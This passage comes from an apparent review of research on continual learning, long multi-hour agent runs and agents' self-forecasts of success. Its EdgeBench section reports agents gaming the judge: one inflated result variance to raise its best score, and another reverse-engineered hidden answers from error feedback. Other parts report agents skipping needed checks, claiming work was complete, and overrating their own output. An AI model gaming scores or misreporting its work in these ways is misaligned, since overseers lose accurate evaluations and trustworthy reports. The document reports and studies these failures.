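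### How the agents failed to learn

In the database domain, agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. In sales forecasting, one agent instead changed its mind too easily, giving the latest result far more weight than its eight or nine earlier rounds. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year until 2039. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated those sales and raised its forecast for 2039 to 499.

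Another agent didn't use information it already had. In the disease domain, each study measures only some of the relevant variables, so the agent has to fill the gaps from earlier studies. At study 15, the current data lacked variables needed for 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables before, but it concluded that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same survival estimates for all 28. It scored 0.005, compared with an average maximum of 0.162.

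Asawa and colleagues also looked separately at the first task after each change of conditions, such as a new poker opponent. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no gain on these tasks, so nearly all their learning came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet with a notepad carried its learning over best, though it adapted more slowly afterwards. Each domain has only a few such changes, so this comparison is based on much less data than the averages.

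An agent also has to turn an experience into a usable lesson. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) taught a model to solve problems and then gave it new inputs. The model solved 94.0% of them after seeing an explanation and code, but only 6.0% after seeing just a question and its answer. The code may account for much of this gap, since a model can run it on new inputs without understanding it. Even so, the result is a warning for multi-day work, where an agent often sees that something worked but not why.

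The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 professional roles. Within each series, knowledge from one assignment is useful in later ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness completed 47.67% of the assignments. Detailed feedback and a second submission raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

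### Checking where an agent's knowledge comes from

An agent that knows where it learned a fact can more easily recheck that fact after a change like the database migration. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested whether agents can trace what they know back to its source. It used the video game Outer Wilds, in which the player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes until the sun explodes. Everything then resets except what the player knows. Players can reach many places only after learning how. For instance, one route passes through an electrical layer that a player can cross only inside a jellyfish.

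Each agent played eight of these loops and recorded what it learned in a knowledge base. After every loop, it answered 164 factual questions about the game and had to cite the moment and place in its recorded play where it had learned each fact. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited images supported it.

With GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, the number of correct answers rose from 24 (14.6% of all questions) after the first loop to 44 (26.8%) after the eighth. The number of correct answers with adequate evidence rose from 18 to 26 according to one judge, and from 19 to 30 according to the other. The agent therefore gained 20 correct answers, but only 8 to 11 correct answers with adequate evidence. Gemini 4 Argon did much worse, rising from 0.6% correct to about 8%.

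There are several possible explanations for the unsupported answers. Outer Wilds came out in 2019, and the researchers took their questions from a public wiki about it, so the models may have known some answers from training. They may have guessed others. The agent may also have seen the evidence but cited it badly. In addition, the judges sometimes rejected good evidence because nobody had told them what a character or object looked like.

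The agent's learning also slowed, even though its number of correct answers kept rising. It uncovered nine of the game's rumours, which are short facts about places to explore, in the first three loops and none in the next five. Of the 21 correct answers it added after the third loop, 12 cited only evidence from earlier loops, so it seems to have been making more use of old evidence while finding less that was new. It wrote 1,046 records without noting any contradiction between them, and it answered none of the ten questions about how to do something.

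Yu and Tian ran each condition only once. The software that turned the agent's decisions into movements was also unreliable, so the experiment can't show whether exploration stalled because the agent planned poorly or because the software failed to carry out its plans.

### The case that notes are not enough

The models' weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, and many researchers doubt that an agent can learn a whole job that way. Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, argued that the inability to learn on the job is the main reason language models can't yet replace most office workers. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. A model would start giving good suggestions after Patel had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it learned. Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement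 after compaction because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes. No beginner could play well on the first try, however good the notes were. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) repeated the argument that an AI that can only leave itself notes in text files could not do whole jobs as well as people.

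The saxophone comparison is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Every student starts as a beginner, whereas a model starts each session with everything it learned in training and needs only what is particular to the job. Some of that fits in one line, such as the fact that 1 January 1900 means "unknown", but an editor's sense of what will interest an audience is much harder to write down. The more a job depends on knowledge that is hard to write down, the more Patel's argument matters.

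Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay that other weaknesses limited AI more than a failure to learn did on most useful tasks. Agents at the time could not match what a programmer did in three hours, which Greenblatt attributed more to poor agent skills and general confusion than to a failure to learn. Greenblatt also thought reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems were worse than people at judging their own results and needed more examples, but Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree and were shrinking.

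Others think that long context and good notes may be enough. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has been more doubtful. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei suggested that in-context learning over very long windows might provide most of the learning needed. A window of 15 million tokens could hold 500 days of experience at 30,000 tokens a day. But an agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, so it would still have to decide which small part of each day's experience to keep.

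*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that ordinary notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. It also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 tends to treat any note at the start of its context as important, even when the note is irrelevant to the task.

The evidence from games partly supports each side. On EBR-bench, the newest models improved with practice almost as much as people did, with no change to their weights. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its notes than when it could also use its earlier reasoning. Patel seems to be right that notes lose something important, but in this case more context helped without any change to the model's weights.

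### Why companies rarely update a model for each user

A language model stores many abilities in the same weights. Training it on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new examples, which can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model trained every night on one company's invoices could gradually become worse at writing code, and the company might not notice until it next used the model for coding.

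*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it learned to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the switch to biology. Repeatedly revising instructions for the latest task can erase earlier learning, just as updating weights can.

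Only one method ended at or above its starting accuracy on all three tasks, and it changes the weights. It uses the model's previous version as a teacher, so that each update stays close to what the model could already do. But this constraint also made it poor at replacing outdated facts in a separate test that used changes to Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning adapted best to the changed facts, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. If an agent's database has just migrated, a method that protects old knowledge could preserve outdated information about the database.

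Separate weights for each user are also expensive to run. A model's weights have to be read from memory to produce each token, and providers use each read to serve many users' requests together. They can't do this if every user has a different model. StationLM's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), a transcript of Patel's essay, estimates that a model such as DeepSeek-V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 requests at once, and that serving a single user with personal weights could be over a hundred times less efficient. A large company with thousands of agents could supply that many requests by itself. Providers can also avoid much of the cost with adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside a shared model.

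Patel also describes safety problems. Companies test a model before release on the assumption that it will not change afterwards. If its weights changed every day, they would have to keep testing it. A malicious user might also be able to train harmful behaviour into a model that others use. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single pre-release test.

### Results on updating weights during use

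Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), some versions compress earlier text into weights, which could also help with limited context. Until recently, such methods were hard to compare with keeping notes or records because studies used different tasks and models.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, 109 tasks across four environments, with a sequence of 21 to 44 related tasks in each. The model attempted each task 16 times before learning from it, and only those attempts counted. The researchers then added successful attempts to the model's context, used all the attempts to train an adapter by reinforcement learning, or did both. The table gives the percentage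 of attempts that succeeded, using the context management method that did best on average.

| | Code repair | App tasks | Simulated laboratory | Database repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Keeping earlier attempts in context helped about two and a half times as much as training the weights with reinforcement learning. Doing both added another 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error for this comparison, but adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four ways of managing context tested. A second training method, in which the model learned to imitate the answers it gave after seeing feedback, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone, so training the weights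 does not always help.

When the agent could see earlier attempts in its context, it stopped looking up things it had already found, such as how an app's functions worked, but it also began to skip checks that each new task still needed. In all 16 attempts at the last database task in one run, it submitted a repair without running any queries. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking, and the agent still avoided repeated lookups. The training rewarded successful attempts, which often included a check, so the agent seems to have learned a habit from training that it did not learn from the examples in context.

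This supports part of Patel's case, that some of what an agent should learn is hard to convey through text. It also shows that on short series of tasks, an agent can learn more from text than from training. Updating the weights worked as well as putting the experience in context only in database repair, which had the longest series, and weight updates might do better still with more experience. However, the model was small and CL-Bench did not test weight updates, so there is still no comparable evidence for the strongest models.

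Other results also suggest modest benefits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, updated an agent's weights during a single long task. A stuck agent repeats itself, and training on the repeated text makes it more likely to stay stuck, so they made repeated phrases count less in training. Success rose by up to 5.0 percentage points on household tasks in a text game and 4.9 points on software repairs, at up to 1.9 times the cost. Most of the benefit came from tasks the model could already do but tended to lose track of, so the method preserved skills more than it taught new ones. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) found that no fixed method of test-time training worked consistently well. A system trained to choose among methods nearly doubled the benefit, compared with using the model without updates.

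Many papers on test-time training measure success by how well the model predicts the text that follows an update. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that this doesn't show lasting memory. A convincing test would remove the original text, ask about it later in different words, and check that the model's other knowledge was intact. Mirtaheri and colleagues' weights-only condition meets part of that standard. The earlier attempts were no longer in the context when the model faced a new task, so the 8-point improvement must have come from the weights. However, they did not test what the model had forgotten.

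## Runs of 12 to 72 hours with continuous feedback

Much of the learning in a multi-day job happens inside a single task, as an agent tries something, sees the result and tries again. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours to do this on each of 134 tasks and recorded how their scores changed. The researchers work at ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group.

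### How EdgeBench works

The tasks come from six families: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimization (such as planning delivery routes), 19 in professional work such as law and finance, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language, and another is to write five parallel exam papers for a college English course. On the tasks with a record of human effort, experts needed an average of 57.2 hours and a maximum of 320.

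An agent can get feedback by running tests and simulators in its own workspace, with no limit on how often. It can also submit its work to a judge, a program that runs hidden tests and returns a score, often with details of what failed. Some tasks limit how often the agent can submit, but it can keep working while it waits for a result. If the agent tries to stop early, the harness prompts it to continue, and if it crashes, the harness restarts it.

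A run's score is its best result so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five models attempted each task, normally three times. The table gives their average scores after different numbers of hours.

| Hours worked | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
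| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours two and four and only 0.4 between hours ten and twelve. Every model had reached more than two thirds of its final score after two hours.

The models worked under different conditions. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with a million-token context window, while the harnesses compacted the other models' context at 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 also had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, so its score partly reflects the reliability of its provider's servers.

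### A smooth curve from uneven runs

Zhu and colleagues fitted each model's average score with a curve they call a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has worked, and S(t) is its average best score by then. Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, and tmid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling. A higher β means more of the progress happens close to tmid. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the curve has the same S-shape that METR uses for success rates, except that it rises with the agent's working time instead of falling with task length.

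A curve with a ceiling of 55, a tmid of 0.8 hours and a β of 1 roughly fits Opus 4.8's scores. It gives 39.3 at two hours, 45.8 at four and 51.6 at twelve, all within half a point of the measured scores. On this curve, the agent reaches half the ceiling after 48 minutes, three quarters after 2.4 hours, 90% after 7.2 hours and 95% after 15.2 hours. The curve reaches 54.4 at 72 hours, so the 60 hours after the twelfth would add less than three points.

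That extrapolation assumes the ceiling stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues warn that the ceiling describes only the period they fitted, since longer work may open up approaches previously out of reach. They also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks. The same type of curve fitted these longer runs closely, which supports the curve's shape but does not show that one ceiling holds from 12 to 72 hours.

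*EdgeBench* (2026), the project's web page, explains in plain terms why the researchers expect this shape. A task's score consists of many small units, such as a passed test or a proved lemma, and each unit an agent completes makes related ones easier. Progress therefore depends both on x, the share of the attainable score the agent already has, and on 1 − x, the share still missing:

dx / d(ln t) = β x (1 − x)

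Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to gain. The product x(1 − x) is 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.0475 at 95% of the attainable score, so progress per doubling of time is about a fifth as fast at 95% as at halfway. The formula uses the logarithm of time because the theory assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching needed. If each level took twice as much searching as the one before, reaching the next level would roughly double the agent's total time.

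The curve explains 99.8% of the variation in average scores, but this is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because a best score can only rise and averaging about 400 runs per model smooths out most irregularities. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. One of them describes an agent that makes repeated independent attempts and learns nothing. Zhu and colleagues prefer the log-sigmoid because of their theory and acknowledge that the data can't distinguish it from its closest alternative.

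They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within one point on average. But the models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours six and twelve, so an error of nearly a point would be a substantial part of that gain.

The average score can also rise smoothly when progress on individual tasks is uneven. Suppose each task required one breakthrough, which came after anywhere from ten minutes to ten hours. The average over many tasks would rise gradually, even though each task's score jumped once and was otherwise flat. ByteDance Seed's announcement, *EdgeBench* (2026), describes some agents that improved steadily, some that stopped improving early and some that were stuck for hours before a breakthrough.

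The average is therefore a poor guide to a particular job. On a task to rebuild parts of a web backend, Opus 4.8 scored zero in every valid run, while GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5. Scores can also vary widely between runs of the same model on the same task. On a task to infer the structure of the seabed from electromagnetic measurements, Opus 4.8 averaged 41.9 with a standard deviation of 47.4. The average curve flattens after eight hours, but a user can't tell from that whether to stop a run that has been stuck for eight hours.

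### What an agent keeps from earlier hours

A rising best score could be due to luck, since an agent that makes more attempts has more chances of a good result. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous runs ended with an average score of 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six attempts.

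For shorter periods, the researchers calculated the expected best of k fresh attempts by averaging the best result over every possible set of k attempts from the six. If three attempts scored 10, 20 and 30, for example, the expected best of two would be 26.7. The continuous runs stayed ahead of this baseline.

The experiment shows that carrying work forward is better than repeatedly starting again, but the agent kept both its lessons and its half-finished program or proof. A fresh agent has to rebuild the unfinished work, and on some tasks two hours may not be enough. The 6.9-point gain therefore combines what the agent learned with what it had already built.

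Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found a similar advantage in records from two other benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, with time limits of 2 to 20 hours. Both benchmarks score work along the way, so the researchers could calculate the effect of a harness cutting a run short and giving its remaining time to a fresh one. Cutting short runs that were still working would have lowered scores by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE.

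Another EdgeBench experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the files from the effect of the agent's context. It uses the Ralph loop, in which a new agent with an empty context window takes over the same workspace at least every two hours. Each agent reads a progress file, which includes the judge's feedback, and updates it for the next one. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. Losing the context did not lower either model's average score when the files and notes were kept.

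Results on individual tasks varied widely, however. With the Ralph loop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 38.5 to 62.2 on locating a source of groundwater pollution but fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on writing a compiler. A fresh start may help an agent abandon a poor approach, but the agent may also lose details that matter in a large program.

A larger context window helped Opus 4.8. On 42 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared a window of one million tokens with one of 200,000, keeping the files and tools the same. Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. For comparison, its score across all 134 tasks rose 4.1 points between hours four and eight.

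This suggests that any harm from context rot was smaller than the harm from compacting the record earlier. The gap also did not widen as the agent accumulated more history, although one might expect it to if each compaction destroyed more useful information. Perhaps the files held most of what mattered from the early hours, and the larger window mainly helped with recent work. Even a million-token window can fill within hours, so Opus 4.8 probably depended partly on summaries in both conditions.

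Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard may also depend on its larger window. It finished 2.9 points ahead, but the larger window added 4.4 points on the 42 tasks, so with a window of 200,000 tokens it might have finished behind. GPT-5.5 might not have gained as much from a larger window, since on EBR-bench it did better when the harness compacted its record earlier.

The value of earlier experience also depends on how much time an agent has for each task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on series of related tasks, with and without what it had retained from earlier ones. As the time per task rose from 15 minutes to an hour, the experienced agent's advantage in its first solution grew, but its advantage in the final result shrank. With more time, an agent starting afresh can apparently discover much of what the experienced agent had retained. The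 experiment had only three repetitions, and an hour is much shorter than an EdgeBench run.

### Inside a 12-hour run

Zhu and colleagues traced one run in detail, in which GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It had data from the LIGO observatory's two detectors but no internet access. The judge scored five parts separately. The signal's waveforms at the two detectors counted for 15% each, the charts of its frequencies over time at the two detectors for 20% each, and the speed and separation of the two black holes for 30%.

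The agent submitted 224 times in 12 hours, about once every three minutes. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in a few large steps. Only 27 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more.

The agent first built a program that produced all the required files. It then replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, which improved its account of the black holes' motion and raised the total score to 47.1. When further direct repairs to the waveforms stalled, the agent split the problem into smaller ones, such as aligning the two detectors and locating the signal in time. Across 40 submissions, seven useful changes brought the score to 52.3.

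The biggest gain came between hours four and five. The judge's separate scores showed that the black holes' motion was the largest remaining weakness, and the agent concentrated on calibrating their masses. The motion score rose from 64.2 to 89.0 and, since it made up 30% of the total, added 7.4 points. For the rest of the run, the agent made no further changes to the motion and worked mainly on the waveform from the Hanford detector. The score for that waveform rose from about 47 to 95, which added another 7.2 points.

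The agent used its score for each part to work out where to look. With only a total score, it would have been much harder for the agent to discover that the motion of the black holes was the problem. Its final result was also uneven, with scores of 42.7 and 44.7 for the two frequency charts. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to calibration and parameter search, which raised the score without producing a coherent analysis of the whole signal.

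Across all tasks, submitting more often did not guarantee a better result. Opus 4.8 submitted less often than GPT-5.5 and scored higher. The stronger agents tended to keep a working version, change one thing at a time and undo changes that lowered the score. Weaker agents more often trusted their own tests too much or combined unrelated changes, making it hard to tell which one had helped.

### Are newer models learning faster?

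Zhu and colleagues also report that the learning speed of the best models doubles about every three months. They measured speed as the average number of points a model gains in two hours. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, they chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average. They tested models released between September 2025 and May 2026.

The two-hour gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.5 in April. Based on those two models alone, it doubled every 74 days. The three-month figure comes from a line fitted to the two leading models at each release date. A larger share of later models' submissions also beat their previous best score, so the trend doesn't come only from making more attempts.

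Calling this "learning speed" assumes that equal first scores mean equal prior knowledge. Two programmers may write equally poor first versions, but the more experienced one will know what to do when a test fails. A newer model could improve faster for the same reason, without being better at learning anything new. It may also write faster and fit more work into two hours.

The trend can't continue for long on this scale. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so a gain of 25 can double once but not twice. Harder tasks would leave room for further growth, but points on them might not be comparable to points on the current tasks.

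### When there is no judge

Best-so-far scoring gives an agent credit for its best version even if it later makes the work worse. This is reasonable if a judge tells the agent which version was best and the agent keeps a copy. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, Zheng and colleagues found that scoring the last submission instead of the best one would lower scores by about eight points. A company that receives the agent's last version may get that lower result.

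Taking the best result also rewards luck when scores are noisy. During EdgeBench's development, an agent made its NetHack program's results more variable to increase the chance of a high score. The best of its 311 submissions scored 1,501, compared with an average of 484. Frequent feedback can also reveal the answers. On a fluid-dynamics task, an agent used the errors reported over more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden values, and scored a perfect 1.000 without modelling the fluid. The best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The researchers changed or removed the affected tasks and added safeguards such as submission limits and hidden random seeds.

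Few ordinary jobs provide a judge like this. In the database migration, it would have been a program that stored the correct state of every invoice and reported a score whenever the agent asked. With those scores, the agent would have learned within minutes that it had marked unpaid invoices as paid. Instead, it has only its own checks, which may all pass even when the data is wrong, and an engineer who looks at its work once a day.

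Improvement also depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved throughout their EdgeBench runs, but neither improved over 30 playthroughs of EBR-bench in July. In most EdgeBench tasks, the agent improves a program, proof or document, so its progress is saved there even if it forgets how it made it. Each EBR-bench playthrough starts the board game from the beginning, so the agent can carry forward only what it has learned.

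*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gives some evidence about newer models working without a judge's scores. In its 50 tasks, written by 17 chip designers, agents design electronic circuits. They have a full specification and a circuit simulator, but they can't see the results of the hidden tests while they work. With two hours per attempt, Claude Fable 5 passed 78.0%, Claude Opus 5 69.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.0%.

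Giving agents six hours instead of two raised the pass rates of five combinations of model, settings and harness by 14 to 20 percentage points. Agents can therefore keep improving for hours without outside scores, at least when they know exactly what the result must do and can simulate it. The researchers consider this consistent with EdgeBench, though they did not test its curve or run their agents for 12 hours.

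The extra time helped only agents that kept exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol ran once per task at each of five levels of reasoning effort. After the second hour, its pass rate rose by ten percentage points at the highest level and six at the second-highest, but did not rise at the other three. At the lowest level, every failed run made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

Outsiders can only partly check EdgeBench. ByteDance has released 51 of the 134 tasks, including all eight games but only four of the 39 in science and machine learning. On the public tasks, Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 1.1 points, 44.2 to 43.1. Zheng and colleagues note that the published learning curves are averages, without data for each run. ByteDance builds its own models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents improve predictably with feedback, although none of the five models on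 the leaderboard is its own.

EdgeBench also overrides the agent's decision about when to finish. On AutoLab, where agents can stop when they like, they ended 66% of runs themselves, typically after about a third of the available time. GPT-5.5 typically used only 21%. Agents claimed that the work was complete in 87% of the runs they ended, and they checked the clock in only a tenth of all runs. They tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but continued. By the deadline, the continued runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

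## Studies of whether agents know when they will fail

An agent that decides when to finish has to judge whether its work is good enough. In the database migration, the agent makes this judgment on Friday evening, when it can either switch over or ask the engineer. Researchers study such judgments by asking agents how likely they are to succeed and comparing the answers with the results.

### When to act, and how to score a forecast

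Suppose a success gains G, a failure loses L, and handing the task to a person gains and loses nothing. An agent with probability p of success should act alone if pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p > L/(G + L). If a failure loses four times what a success gains, the agent should act alone only when p is above 80%. In the migration, asking a person delayed the work by a night, which is why the threshold there was 90%.

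To measure calibration error, researchers sort forecasts into groups, usually one for each tenth of the scale. They calculate the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower values are better on both measures.

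Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table compares four invented agents on the same 100 tasks. Each completes 90% of the 50 easy tasks and 10% of the 50 hard ones. The last column shows the net gain if each agent acts alone only when it is more than 80% confident of success, with 1 point for a success and −4 for a failure.

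| Agent's forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 92% for every task | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.5 | −150 |
| 99% for easy tasks, 85% for hard | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.9 | −150 |
| 90% for easy tasks, 10% for hard | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 25 |

An agent that succeeds at half its tasks and forecasts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it asks for help with everything. An agent that forecasts 99% for easy tasks and 85% for hard ones can tell them apart, yet it attempts them all and loses as much as an agent that forecasts 92% for everything. Its owner could fix this by checking how often its past 85% forecasts came true. The same correction could help the agent that always forecasts 92% only by stopping it from acting at all.

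Overconfidence does more damage on longer jobs because the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. Suppose an agent believes it has a 95% chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage job, but the real chance is 80%. It believes it has a 60% chance of completing the job (0.95¹⁰), but the actual chance is 11% (0.8¹⁰). If it applies the four-to-one rule only to the next stage, it never asks, because 95% is always above the threshold. If it applied the rule to the whole job, it would ask before starting, because even its inflated estimate of 60% is below the threshold.

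*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated on each step and still be poorly calibrated on the whole run. An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success for every step and completes 80% of steps is calibrated on each step. It would finish 11% of ten-step jobs if its failures were independent, but 80% if they all fell in the same 20% of jobs. Lin and colleagues found that errors within real runs are linked, so an agent can't multiply its step forecasts together to get a reliable forecast for the whole run.

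### Forecasts before, during and after a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on forecasts of their own success. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

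The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After nine contracts, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though it got no better at predicting which ones it would complete successfully. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

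In another experiment, ten models attempted 499 software repairs and forecast their chances of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The Sonnet models became confident quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

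*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used separate agents to make the forecasts. They ran the same model as the agent that did the work. The 100 tasks were software changes averaging 107 lines across four files, and an attempt took up to about 15 minutes. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it read the unfinished run at three points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. The table gives the average forecast in percent.

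| When the forecaster was asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| After 50% of the steps | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| After 75% of the steps | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the attempt | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the attempt, told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

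Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell good changes from bad ones. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the attempt to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but a reviewer that has seen the finished change ought to do clearly better than a forecaster that has seen only the request and the existing code.

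Drops in confidence during a run were mostly uninformative about whether the attempt would succeed. Claude's confidence fell on 97% of tasks and GPT's on 71%, by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have abandoned many that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints.

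These results seem to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. In that experiment, each agent judged its own run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had one agent read another's run. An observer may notice confusion that the working agent has already dismissed. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the different results.

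*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a more recent study, found clearer improvement over the course of a run. It tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a robot or a simulated body. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything, and they lowered their forecasts as they worked. All eight models' judgments after the run were more accurate than their forecasts before it. But the models also became more confident in those judgments, and their final calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

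Lin and colleagues followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple formula based on the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The researchers therefore recommend measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints, which would matter even more for multi-day tasks.

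### Newer models

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then rate their own work from 0 to 100. The study compared each rating with the rebuilt program's score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving ratings in the mid-90s to programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than ten points too low.

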